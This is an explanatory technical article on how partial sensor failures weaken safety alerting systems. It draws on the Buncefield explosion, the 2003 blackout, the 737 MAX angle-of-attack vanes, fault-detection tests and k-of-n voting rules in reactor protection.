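# Partial sensor failure in safety alerting systems and how reduced confidence is reported to operators

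## What a safety alert depends on and what silence means

A safety alerting system warns people of a hazard by applying a rule to measurements. Smoke detectors, earthquake warnings on mobile phones, hospital monitors and the traffic alerts in an airliner's cockpit all work this way. These systems are silent most of the time, and the people who rely on them take the silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. That inference is only as reliable as the measurements. In a partial sensor failure, some inputs disappear or become inaccurate while the system keeps running. The screen stays lit and the alarm stays quiet, but the silence may now be much weaker evidence that there is no hazard.

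### From the sensor to the operator

Suppose a petrol tank has three level sensors near the top, each of which turns the height of the liquid into an electrical signal. A computer applies an alerting algorithm, the rule or model that turns sensor inputs into a decision to alert or stay silent. It might alert when at least two of the three sensors read high, an example of what engineers call a k-of-n rule. The display then turns the tank's symbol red and sounds a horn. An operator, who sees only this final output, closes the inlet valve. A lecture on signal detection from MIT OpenCourseWare describes the same chain of sensor, threshold, and display or alert for radar and engine-fire detection.

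*Lessons on overfill protection*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), counts the operator's response as part of the protection system and advises setting alarm levels by the pumping rate and the time people need to react. The lead time is the interval between the alert and the hazard. If 300 cubic metres of space remain above the alarm level, the operator has about 33 minutes when a pipeline delivers 550 cubic metres an hour, and 20 minutes when it delivers 900.

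Those two flow rates come from a fuel depot in Hertfordshire that exploded in December 2005. *Buncefield*, the account by the British regulators (the Competent Authority), records that the flow in one pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion, without the supervisors' knowledge. Tank 912 had a gauge that fed a control-room screen and three alarms set at successive heights. It also had an independent switch, which should have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves. At 03:05 the gauge stuck. Petrol kept rising, but the reading stayed below all three alarm levels, so none of those alarms could sound. The switch did not work either, because its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position and the contractor had not fitted one, apparently thinking the padlock was an anti-tamper device.

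Petrol was spilling from the roof of Tank 912 by 05:37, and the vapour exploded just after 06:01, injuring more than 40 people. For two and a half hours before the spill, the control room screen was working and showed a plausible level, and no alarm sounded. The tank's gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. The supervisors were used to relying on alarms to know when to act, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows on the only screen.

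### Missed alerts, false alerts and the trade between them

A false alert is one issued when there is no hazard. A missed alert occurs when the system gives no alert for a hazard, or gives one too late to act on. American tornado warnings illustrate why late alerts should count as missed. Until October 2007, the National Weather Service counted a tornado as detected even if it issued the warning after the tornado had formed. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, point out that under that definition a service could earn a perfect score without ever warning anyone beforehand.

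Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. If the depot lowers the alarm level on its tank, alerts come earlier and the system misses fewer overfills, but the horn also sounds for deliveries that were about to stop anyway. Raising the level does the reverse. Kuchar (1997), in *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, plotted this tradeoff as a curve of unnecessary alerts against collisions, so that a designer could choose a point on it.

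Brooks and Correia found that the Weather Service had moved along such a curve. In 2012 the default duration of its warnings fell, and forecasters apparently began giving more weight to avoiding false alarms. False alarms became less common, but the share of tornadoes with a warning in advance fell from 70% in 2011 to about 50% in 2013–2016. For those tornadoes, the average lead time fell from 18.8 minutes (1986–2011) to 15.6 (2012–2016). A later review, *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), fits this pattern. It reports that the Service met its false-alarm goal in 9 of 12 years but consistently missed its goals for detection and lead time.

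However, a warning system can sometimes reduce both missed alerts and false alarms. Between 1986 and the early 2000s, the share of tornadoes with advance warning rose from about a quarter to two thirds, while false alarms slowly became less common. Signal detection theory, which Brooks and Correia use, accounts for this by separating the quality of a warning system from its threshold. Better information reduces both kinds of error, whereas changing the threshold reduces one and increases the other. A partial sensor failure can increase both at the same threshold, and changing the threshold cannot restore the lost information.

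### Total failure and partial failure

Even a total failure can go unnoticed, although it is usually obvious because the screen goes dark or the readings vanish. One unnoticed failure contributed to the largest blackout in North American history. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, failed shortly after 14:14. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, nobody in the control room realised for over an hour that the computers were not working properly, although the company's IT staff were already trying to repair them. When a neighbouring utility called about a line that had tripped and come back, FirstEnergy had no alarm or log of the event. Relying on outdated information, the operators discounted what others told them. The Task Force notes that an alarm system can include an alarm for its own failure,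 but FirstEnergy's did not.

Partial failure is harder to notice because most of what the operator sees is still true. It often leads to unreported degradation, in which inputs are impaired but the display still indicates normal operation. Even safety analysts can confuse a system that has stopped with one that is running but misses a hazard. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), which examines a proximity alert that relies on a machine-learnt sign detector, corrects an earlier analysis that treated a missing alert as equivalent to losing the alerting function. This matters because a self-check that confirms the function is running would detect the loss of that function but not a missed hazard.

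### How inputs degrade

ISO 26262, the standard for electronic safety in road vehicles, uses the terms fault, error and failure, which can describe how a broken part leads to a missed alert. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault as an abnormal condition, an error as a discrepancy between a measured value and the correct one, and a failure as the end of an intended behaviour. In Tank 912, the sticking mechanism was the fault, the frozen level reading was the error, and the alarm's inability to sound was the failure.

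A degraded input is one that is missing, late, stuck, drifting, biased or unusually noisy.

| Degraded input | What the alerting algorithm receives | Physical example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No value | A loose cable cuts off a level sensor |
| Late | A value that describes an earlier moment | An oxygen sensor far from a gas leak responds only when the thin air reaches it |
| Stuck | The same value, whatever the true level | A tank gauge jams while petrol keeps rising |
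| Drifting | A value whose error grows with time | Heat gradually shifts the calibration of a lidar, a laser range sensor |
| Biased | A value with a constant error | A knock leaves a car's radar pointing slightly off axis |
| Noisy | A value with large random errors | Traffic shakes a seismometer in a city |

Missing inputs are the easiest failures to recognise. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026) uses the absence of any transmission to identify a failed sensor, without inspecting its values. *Tureis* (2026), a study of smart-home sensors, separates "fail-stop" faults, which shut the sensor down, from faults that leave it sending wrong data. A missing input can still do harm, because if the alert rule needs every sensor to agree, losing one makes an alert impossible, as *Decision Age* (2026) points out.

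Wrong data can look reasonable. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) defines the common faults as small changes to a correct reading *x*. A bias adds a constant *b* to *x*. A linear drift adds an error that grows steadily from zero to *b* over a given period. Noise adds a new random number at each time step, and a stuck sensor returns *b* regardless of *x*. All of these faults can leave the reading within its valid range. In one of the paper's examples, a constant offset on one of six wrist-worn sensor channels spoiled a neural network's estimate of heart rate.

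In the tank, a sensor biased low contributes to missed alerts, one biased high contributes to false alerts, and a noisy one can contribute to either. A late reading shortens the lead time. At 900 cubic metres an hour, a reading that is five minutes late misses 75 cubic metres of petrol. Shorter delays matter when the hazard moves faster. In *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, Lux, Saunders and colleagues (2026) report that, for a magnitude-7.0 earthquake off California, the longest warnings before potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds, and data from most stations arrived less than two seconds late. A five-second delay would not matter in a tank farm, but it could have used up the shortest of those warnings.

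Using several sensors protects against a single bad one only if they fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables or corrupts several sensors together. ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system for the American West Coast, had such a failure on 4 December 2025, when it sent phones an alert for a magnitude-5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), a preliminary account from the United States Geological Survey, traces the alert to false readings from five seismometers. Three of them shared a malfunctioning communications link, a fourth was itself faulty, and the fifth had picked up local noise in a town. Agreement among five stations would normally be strong evidence of an earthquake, but the three on the shared link provided little more evidence than one station would. The alarms at Buncefield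 had the same weakness, and a single jammed gauge kept three of them from sounding.

### What silence is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hazard once the operator knows that the alarm is silent. Let *h* be the probability of a hazard in a given period, *m* the miss rate (the share of hazards that bring no alert) and *f* the false-alert rate (the share of hazard-free periods that bring one). Then

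P(hazard | silence) = *hm* / [*hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)]

In an illustrative case, the hazard probability is 1%, the false-alert rate is 2%, and a partial sensor failure raises the miss rate from 5% to 50%.

| Out of 10,000 periods | Miss rate 5% | Miss rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, alert | 95 | 50 |
| Hazard, silence | 5 | 50 |
| No hazard, alert | 198 | 198 |
| No hazard, silence | 9,702 | 9,702 |
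| Chance of a hazard given silence | 5 in 9,707, about 0.05% | 50 in 9,752, about 0.5% |

Silence from the degraded system leaves about ten times as much risk as silence from the intact one, but the display looks the same. If the risk is 1% before anyone looks at the alarm, silence lowers it to just over 0.05% when the system is intact, but only to 0.5% when it is degraded.

Nor would the operator be likely to notice the change from the number of alerts, which falls from 293 to 248 in 10,000 periods. If a period is an eight-hour shift, that is a difference of 45 alerts in about nine years. Most of the alerts are false in any case, 198 of the 293, or 68%, even though the false-alert rate is only 2%. (The Weather Service's "false alarm ratio" is this second kind of figure, the share of warnings that prove false, and its goal is to keep the ratio at or below 71%.)

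Whether an increase from 0.05% to 0.5% is tolerable depends on how much harm the hazard would do and how likely it was to begin with. For a nearly full tank with petrol still flowing in, the initial probability of a hazard might be better set at 10% than 1%, and the chance of a hazard given silence would then rise from 0.6% to 5.4%. The calculation also assumes that the sensor failure is unrelated to the hazard, which is often too optimistic. Fog, for example, degrades a car's camera and also makes a collision more likely.

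### The three messages

An operator therefore needs three distinct messages: hazard detected, no hazard detected, and unable to tell. An alarm that can only be on or off is silent for both of the last two, so the operator can't distinguish them.

Some fields already distinguish faults in monitoring equipment from changes in what it monitors. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which covers the underground halls of the Large Hadron Collider, warns against automatically taking a failed oxygen-monitoring channel as evidence of a normal atmosphere. In hospitals, the medical alarm standard IEC 60601-1-8 distinguishes physiological alarm conditions from technical ones, such as a detached electrode. As quoted by the Johner Institute, the standard defines physiological conditions as arising from a "monitored patient-related variable".

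Deciding when the third message should begin is harder. *InletScope* (2026), an alarm for the sudden breakdown of airflow in a supersonic engine inlet, averages the hazard probabilities from whichever pressure sensors are available and correctly returns no risk value when there are none. But with a single sensor left, it still outputs one probability and compares it with the same threshold as before, and that probability doesn't show that it came from only one sensor. In the three-sensor tank, "unable to tell" has to begin before the last sensor fails. If two sensors stick at a low reading, a rule that needs two high readings can never be satisfied, even if the tank is full and the third sensor works. To decide when to send the message, the system needs some record of which inputs are sound, such as a validity status sent with each reading.

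An "unable to tell" message on a screen gives people a reason to look elsewhere. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force observes that operators who know their alarms have failed can still monitor a power grid by scanning the displays manually, although this is laborious. At Buncefield, the supervisors had no working button to stop the pipeline filling Tank 912, but they could have telephoned another terminal to have it shut.

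## Detecting that a sensor has failed

A system can report that it cannot tell whether a hazard exists only if it can recognise bad inputs. The evidence of a fault is a reading that is physically impossible, differs from that of a second sensor, or does not fit what the rest of the machine is doing. Tests that use more information detect more kinds of fault, but they need more hardware or engineering and add new ways to wrongly reject a healthy sensor.

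Much of the early work on these tests concerned jet engines, where sensors were among the least reliable parts of the new electronic controls. *Sensor Failure Detection for Jet Engines* (Merrill, 1988), a survey from NASA's Lewis Research Center, separates hard failures from soft ones. Hard failures produce out-of-range readings or large errors, while soft failures produce drift or small errors within the normal range. The table lists the main tests in order of the information they need.

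| Test | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | One reading and its physical limits | A broken wire that drives the signal off its scale | Any error within the limits |
| Rate of change | Successive readings | Jumps and spikes | Slow drift, or a bias present from the start |
| Frozen value | A longer run of readings | A stuck sensor | A stuck sensor whose electronics still add noise |
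| Timeout | A clock | Missing and late data | Wrong values that arrive on time |
| Comparison of duplicates | A second sensor | Bias, drift, noise or sticking in either sensor | Errors that both sensors share |
| Comparison with a prediction | A model and other sensors | The same faults in a sensor that has no duplicate | Errors no larger than the model's own |

### Checks on one sensor

In a 1974 turbojet experiment described by Merrill, Wallhagen and Arpasi used a rate-of-change check to detect sensor failures. Every 15 milliseconds, their computer compared the rates of change of rotor speed and compressor pressure with preset limits. It declared a failure after four consecutive violations. If noise alone broke a limit once in 100 checks, independently each time, four violations in a row would occur by chance only once in 100 million. Waiting for four violations would take about 60 milliseconds.

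The computer then replaced the failed reading with a value from a stored table. With one sensor failed, the engine held its speed to within 1% and reached 92% of maximum thrust. With both sensors failed, it reached 87%, but acceleration had to take 30 seconds instead of 3. Merrill calls the detection reliable, but the experiment covered only hard failures.

A frozen-value check flags a sensor whose reading has stayed the same for implausibly long. The time limit should depend on whether the measured quantity is expected to change. The level in a closed tank can stay constant all night, but at Buncefield petrol was flowing in at 550 cubic metres an hour, so a gauge that stayed still for ten minutes had failed to record more than 90 cubic metres. A check that accounted for the inflow could have flagged the gauge long before the tank overflowed.

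Timeouts easily detect missing data, and they detect late data if each reading includes the time of measurement. They can't detect a slow sensor that sends its readings on time but reports conditions from some minutes earlier.

*Signal Processing in Local Sensor Validation* (Yung, 1992), an Oxford doctoral thesis, took single-sensor checks much further. A genuine change in the measured quantity can look just like a fault, so Yung concentrated on fluctuations too fast for the physical process to produce. Heated water, for example, cannot change temperature many times a second, so a flicker at that speed must come from the sensor or its wiring. The method builds a statistical description of these fast fluctuations during a fault-free period, then runs separate indicators for limits, jumps, noise and drift. It worked on a bench-top thermocouple and in simulations. The only thing an engineer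 has to know about the process is how fast it can change.

Comparing a sensor's behaviour with its own past to detect faults requires an initial period without faults. If someone miscalibrated the sensor before installing it, its later behaviour will match its earlier behaviour, and a constant error may leave no trace in the signal.

### Two sensors and three

A second sensor reveals such an error immediately. According to Merrill, comparing duplicate sensors works for both hard and soft failures, because any discrepancy larger than the sensors' normal tolerance indicates a fault. If one thermometer reads 40 degrees and its duplicate reads 61, at least one is wrong, but the 21-degree difference doesn't show which.

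Suppose three sensors read 40, 40 and 61. The first two agree, so the simplest explanation is that the third is wrong. Once a fault is detected, identifying which sensor caused it is called fault isolation. In *Sensor Failure Detection System*, a report by the engine maker Pratt & Whitney for NASA, Beattie, LaPrad and colleagues (1981) accept that voting among three sensors finds soft failures, but object that the extra sensors add cost, weight and complexity, and make the control system fail more often because it has more parts that can fail.

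The vote can also fail when faulty sensors agree with each other. If a common-cause failure adds 21 degrees to two of the three, the readings become 40, 61 and 61, and the vote rejects the only accurate sensor. As with the false earthquake alert in Nevada, more sensors on the same link would not help. A different type of sensor, a separate route for the data, or a calculation from other measurements might help.

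### Comparison with a model's prediction

Engineers call this last option analytical redundancy. Instead of fitting another sensor, they calculate what the existing one ought to read. In a jet engine, for example, the temperature at the compressor's exit follows from the rotor speed, the pressure ratio and the inlet temperature. The residual is the difference between the reading *y* and the predicted value *ŷ*:

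r = y − ŷ

Merrill identifies the Pratt & Whitney PW2037 as the first engine in operation to use the technique. It has two sensors for a measurement, and its computer compares their readings. If the readings disagree, the computer compares both with the calculated value to find the faulty sensor, and continues with the good one. The calculated value therefore serves as a third reading, and it can also replace the measurement if both sensors fail.

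Often a fault is too small to stand out in any one residual. Beattie and colleagues therefore tested for soft failures with a weighted sum of squared residuals. In its simplest form, for *n* sensors, this is

W = r₁²/σ₁² + r₂²/σ₂² + … + rₙ²/σₙ²

where σ is the standard deviation of each residual when everything works. Dividing by σ² puts centimetres and kilopascals on a common scale and gives less weight to sensors that are noisy anyway. The system reports a fault when *W* exceeds a threshold. (Satellite-navigation receivers apply related tests to their distances from several satellites.)

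Suppose a computer predicts the level in a petrol tank, the pressure at its base and the inflow, and that the residuals normally have standard deviations of 1 centimetre, 0.1 kilopascals and 10 cubic metres an hour. At one check the residuals are −3 centimetres, +0.05 kilopascals and −10 cubic metres an hour. Then

W = 3² + 0.5² + 1² = 10.25

If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, *W* exceeds 11.3 in 1% of checks on a healthy system. With the threshold at 11.3, the computer reports nothing. If the level gauge had been 4 centimetres low instead of 3, *W* would have been 17.25 and the computer would have reported a fault.

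Adding up the results of several checks reveals the smaller error. Ten checks like the first total 102.5, while a healthy system's ten-check total exceeds 50.9 only 1% of the time. Detection is slower because it requires ten checks.

Choosing the threshold involves a similar trade-off. Suppose the computer makes one independent check a minute, and the level gauge drifts by 1 millimetre a minute while the other sensors stay accurate.

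| Threshold for *W* | False fault reports | Time for the drift alone to reach the threshold | Gauge error by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 | 14 a day | 34 minutes | 3.4 cm |
| 16.3 | 1.4 a day | 40 minutes | 4.0 cm |
| 25.9 | 1 in about ten weeks | 51 minutes | 5.1 cm |

In this example, cutting false reports a thousandfold delays detection by only 17 minutes, because large random errors are very rare in a normal distribution. Large residuals are more common in practice, mostly because the model has errors too. Beattie and colleagues list reasons why a prediction needs a tolerance band even when every sensor works: engines differ from one another, they wear, they supply varying amounts of air and power to the aircraft, and they behave differently while accelerating. Merrill cites work by Leininger showing that an inaccurate model biases the residuals, just as a biased sensor does. A model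 of the Buncefield tank that assumed an inflow of 550 cubic metres an hour would have indicated a fault in a healthy gauge once the flow rose to 900. A designer can widen the tolerance to allow for such errors, but sensor errors of the same size then go undetected.

A slow drift can go entirely undetected if the faulty sensor influences the prediction. Many of these systems use a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the next readings and then corrects its estimate towards the readings that arrive. Suppose the drifting gauge is the filter's only source for the level, and the filter corrects its estimate by a tenth of the residual each minute. The drift adds 1 millimetre a minute to the residual, so the residual settles at 1 centimetre, where the correction removes 1 millimetre a minute. After a day the gauge is wrong by 1.44 metres, but the residual is still 1 centimetre and contributes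 only 1 to *W*.

The remedy is to make predictions without the suspect sensor. Beattie and colleagues ran a bank of Kalman filters, each designed for the failure of one particular sensor. When *W* crossed its threshold, a likelihood test picked the filter whose assumption best fitted the data, and the main filter then continued without the sensor identified as failed. Hard failures did not require the filter bank or the likelihood test, because one residual was large enough to identify the failed sensor by itself.

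They compared this design with an older method, based on fixed curves relating one engine measurement to others, in a simulation of the F100 fighter engine. The two performed about equally well. The filters were easier to design systematically than the curves, which took a lot of trial and error, but the simplified engine model behind the filters was not accurate enough at several flight conditions. Merrill also describes a doctoral thesis by Meserole in which a related filter, also tested on a simulated F100, detected changes of 2 to 5% in one or more measurements. In both simulations, the engineers knew exactly which sensor had failed and when.

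A residual cannot always distinguish a faulty sensor from a change in the machine. Argonne National Laboratory, an American government research centre, gives an example from a high-pressure feedwater system in which one sensor had a calibration error. Its diagnostic method assigned significant probability to a fault in each of four sensors and to a leak in a heater. It rated the sensor faults as more likely than the leak but could not identify which of the four sensors was faulty. The laboratory's solution is to find the cheapest additional sensor that would narrow the diagnosis to one explanation.

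This ambiguity is serious for an alerting system because a hazard also makes readings depart from the model's predictions. If a fault detector's threshold is too low, it may discard the first accurate readings of an emergency.

### The angle-of-attack vanes of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, show how important the choice of test can be. The aircraft has two small vanes, one on each side of its nose, that turn with the airflow to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If this angle grows too large, the wings stall and lose lift. Computers use the vanes' readings to warn of a stall and to correct the displayed airspeed and altitude.

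Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off West Java on 29 October 2018. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes faults in two successive left vanes. The original vane had a broken coil that interrupted the signal when the vane was cold. The aircraft's computers monitor the vane's circuits, so they marked the data as invalid and replaced the captain's speed and altitude readings with amber flags. A maintenance message recorded the signal as out of range. After several such episodes, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the vane on 28 October.

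The replacement read about 21° too high. Its electrical signal was sound and its values were physically possible, so the circuit monitors did not detect a fault. KNKT concluded that a repair shop in Florida had most likely miscalibrated it. Each vane contains two resolvers, devices that measure its rotation independently and feed separate computers. If one switch on the shop's test instrument was in the wrong position, the calibration could introduce a bias into both resolvers, and the final test would not detect it. Comparing the two resolvers would then not have revealed the error, and a majority vote between them and a resolver from the right vane would have selected the wrong value.

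A test after installation should have caught the error, and KNKT could not establish that the engineer had completed it successfully.

The remaining safeguard was to compare the left vane with the right one. Boeing had specified that an AOA DISAGREE message should appear whenever the two differed by at least 10° for 10 continuous seconds in flight. The error here was twice that limit, but the message never appeared because the delivered software activated it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20% of airlines had chosen the indicator, and Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020.

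Boeing argued that the AOA DISAGREE message was supplementary, because pilots fly by airspeed, altitude and attitude, and the procedure for the message did not ask them to do anything. KNKT held that its absence made the fault harder for both the crew and maintenance staff to diagnose. The flight before the accident supports KNKT's view. The same vane had triggered a false stall warning on that flight, but the crew's written report mentioned disagreements in airspeed and altitude and a warning light for the control forces. The engineer in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector and left the vane in place. An AOA DISAGREE message would have directed him to the vanes, although it could not have identified the faulty one.

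The next morning, just after take-off, the captain's stick shaker began vibrating the control column to warn of a stall. It continued even though the other instruments showed a fairly level aircraft at a fairly high speed. When the crew retracted the flaps, a program called MCAS began to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS was designed to do this at high angles of attack, and it read the angle from a single vane, which on that flight was the left one. The right vane was accurate throughout, but MCAS did not compare the two. KNKT concluded that the design was vulnerable to a single sensor failure.

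The second aircraft, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in March 2019. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, its left angle-of-attack value became erroneous 10 seconds after the nose lifted for take-off and set off the stick shaker. The captain's displayed speed fell from 170 to 156 knots, while the minimum speed marked on the same display rose to 170. Because the data went wrong during the flight, a check against the vane's own history would have had a change to detect, unlike on the Lion Air flight, where the vane was wrong from the start.

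Such failures are rare. Boeing told KNKT that the 737 had 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly due to angle-of-attack failures, in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours. Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10* reports that the two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

### Changes to the 737 MAX since the accidents

The FAA (2020), the American regulator, ordered new software for the flight-control computers and displays, a test of the angle-of-attack sensor system and revised crew procedures before the aircraft could return to service. It also tightened the conditions under which airlines may fly the aircraft with certain systems out of order. Boeing had told KNKT that its new display software would make the AOA DISAGREE alert available to all customers. Canada's regulator also required a way to switch off the stick shaker when it activates falsely.

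Even when it works, the AOA DISAGREE message does not show pilots which of the two vanes is wrong. Boeing's more recent redesign also identifies the faulty vane. *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (Boeing, 2026) describes five monitors that check each vane against the way a healthy one behaves in particular situations. The vane should swing briefly to a high value at lift-off, then read near zero once the aircraft has gained enough speed. A bird strike can push the vane to a very high value and cut its anti-icing current, a combination that marks the reading as false. If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots' displays show AOA FAIL with the side of the faulty vane. A vane that reads 21° too high ought to fail the near-zero check soon after take-off. Pilots also get a switch to silence the stick shaker in case the monitors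 miss a fault.

These checks compare each vane's reading with a simple model of what the airflow must be doing at that moment, so they don't need a third vane. Because they apply at specific points in a flight, they also avoid some of the difficulty of predicting an angle continuously.

Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records of the 737 MAX and its predecessor for angle-of-attack failures, and state that the new monitors would have detected every one. This is encouraging because the failures happened in service, whereas the older engine studies relied largely on simulated faults. However, Boeing was assessing its own product, and it does not give the number of failures or how often the monitors would have rejected a healthy vane on the other flights. The rate of false rejections matters a great deal for a stall warning because the monitors can remove a vane's data from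 the systems that use it.

Congress made the redesign compulsory in December 2022, when it waived a deadline for modern crew-alerting systems on the two 737 MAX models that still lacked approval, the 737-7 and the 737-10. FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) ties the new deadlines to the approval of the 737-10. Starting one year after that approval, a newly built MAX must have an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a means to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, or their equivalents, to receive an airworthiness certificate. Every MAX must have them to fly once three years have passed since the approval.

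The FAA (2026) approved the 737-7, with updates to its flight-control software and crew alerting, on 3 August 2026. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026) reports that the agency approved the 737-10, with the enhanced angle-of-attack system, on 20 October. The deadlines for fitting the system are therefore October 2027 for new aircraft and October 2029 for the existing fleet, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAX aircraft by the end of September 2026, before the system's debut, and airlines have until October 2029 to retrofit those they still fly.

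## Voting rules when a sensor drops out

When a sensor fails, an alerting rule that counts sensor votes has one fewer reliable vote. The system may then miss more hazards or give more false alerts, depending on what the faulty sensor still reports and how the system treats it.

### The arithmetic of a k-of-n rule

Suppose *n* sensors judge independently whether there is a hazard, and each indicates one with probability *p*. The probability that at least *k* of them do so is

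P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* sensors from *n*. With *p* set to the chance that a sensor detects a real hazard, the formula gives the rule's detection rate. With *p* set to the chance of a false indication, it gives the false-alert rate.

Suppose each of three sensors independently detects a hazard with probability 0.9. All three detect it with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two do so with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. A two-of-three rule therefore detects 97.2% of hazards.

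| Rule | Hazards detected | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90% | 1% |
| One-of-two | 99% | 1.99% |
| Two-of-two | 81% | 0.01% |
| One-of-three | 99.9% | 2.97% |
| Two-of-three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| Two-of-four | 99.6% | 0.06% |

Two-of-three is better than a single sensor on both counts, which no change to the single sensor's threshold could achieve.

Nuclear engineers chose their voting rules largely by considering what one failure could do. In a reactor, a channel is a sensor with its own electronics, and it trips when it votes to shut the reactor down. According to *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a reactor with only one channel is unprotected if that channel fails to trip when it should. Under a one-of-two rule, the other channel can still shut the reactor down, but either channel can also cause an unnecessary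 shutdown. Under a two-of-three rule, one faulty channel can neither prevent a needed shutdown nor cause an unnecessary one. *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), by the consultancy Kenexis, notes that in other industries the choice also depends on the cost of an unnecessary shutdown.

### How an unnoticed failure changes the rule

Suppose one of the three level sensors in a petrol tank jams at a low reading. The computer still requires two high readings, so both working sensors must now detect the rising petrol. This turns the two-of-three rule into a two-of-two rule and raises the share of missed overfills from 2.8% to 19%.

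If the sensor jams at a high reading instead, it always votes for an alert, so the rule becomes one-of-two for the remaining sensors. This rule misses only 1% of overfills, but false alerts rise from 0.03% to 1.99%, a 67-fold increase. In general, with *s* sensors stuck silent and *a* stuck in alarm, a k-of-n rule becomes (k − a)-of-(n − s − a).

The same conversions, from two-of-three voting to one-of-two or two-of-two, appear in the NRC's *Engineered Safety Feature Actuation System (ESFAS) Instrumentation* (2001), which covers the signals that start a reactor's emergency cooling. The NRC still counts the function as operable in both cases. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* derives the conversions for controllers that shut equipment down by cutting its power. A controller output that fails as an open circuit cuts the power, which counts as a vote to shut down and leaves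 one-of-two voting. An output that fails as a short circuit keeps the power on, which leaves two-of-two voting.

A channel stuck in alarm is much easier to notice than one stuck silent. In the reactor design that the NRC's training manual describes, one tripped channel cannot shut the reactor down, but it lights a lamp on its own panel and sets off an alarm in the control room, so staff learn of it almost at once. A channel stuck silent makes missed alerts more common, and it looks exactly like a healthy one until someone tests it or compares it with the others.

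A sensor stuck silent also removes the system's margin for another failure. A design's hardware fault tolerance is the number of dangerous faults it can survive. The trade magazine PTQ, in its *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024), gives this number as one for two-of-three voting and zero for two-of-two. A tank with one sensor stuck silent may keep detecting most overfills for months, but a second silent failure would disable the alarm.

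### Choosing what to do with a known fault

Designers can set the voting rule to count a sensor that the system has detected as faulty as alarming, count it as silent, or remove it and use a new *k* for the remaining sensors.

| Treatment of one faulty sensor | Two-of-three becomes | Two-of-four becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as alarming | One-of-two | One-of-three |
| Count it as silent | Two-of-two | Two-of-three |
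| Remove it and reset *k* | Either of these | One-, two- or three-of-three |

When one of three sensors fails, removing it and resetting *k* gives the designer no new options, because two sensors allow only two rules. The designer must accept either 19% missed alerts, by requiring both sensors to agree, or 1.99% false alerts, by alerting on either one. With four sensors, counting the faulty one as silent leaves a two-of-three rule, which is a good compromise because it still detects 97.2% of hazards with 0.03% false alerts.

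Many reactors have four channels, partly so that technicians can test one without letting a single false signal shut the plant down. According to the NRC's manual, technicians test a channel in a two-of-three system by putting it in a tripped state, which leaves a one-of-two rule, so a false signal from either remaining channel would cause an unnecessary shutdown. In a two-of-four system, they can bypass the channel instead, which removes its vote and leaves a two-of-three rule. Curtiss-Wright, which sells equipment for such tests, states in its *RPS Test Box Fact Sheet* (2023) that many plants now test this way.

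Bypassing is risky because staff could bypass too many channels at once. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two planned reactors in Texas, describes key-operated bypass switches and interlocks that restrict bypassing several divisions at the same time.

The NRC generally prefers to count a failed channel as alarming, or "in trip", but allows time to do so. NRC's *Westinghouse STS*, a set of model operating rules for one family of American reactors, gives staff 72 hours to place a failed channel in trip for many of the signals that shut a reactor down. The period can differ if the plant has an approved method of calculating it from risk. If staff miss the deadline, they must generally shut the reactor down within another six hours. They may bypass the failed channel for up to 12 hours while testing the others, because tripping a second channel for a test would otherwise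 complete the vote and shut the reactor down.

Until staff trip it, a channel that failed silent leaves a three-channel function on two-of-two. With the illustrative sensors, that would mean up to three days of detecting 81% of hazards instead of 97.2%. (Real reactor channels are far more reliable than these sensors, so the actual loss is much smaller.)

The NRC weighed this cost when a report on Westinghouse reactors proposed leaving failed channels untripped for longer and testing channels quarterly instead of monthly. In *Issue 112*, the agency expected the shutdown system to be slightly less available but unnecessary shutdowns to become rarer. It expected the risk of a core melt to rise for accidents in which the reactor failed to shut down and fall for those that began with an unnecessary shutdown. False alerts therefore carry a safety risk as well as a financial cost. NRC staff accepted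 the proposal with limitations.

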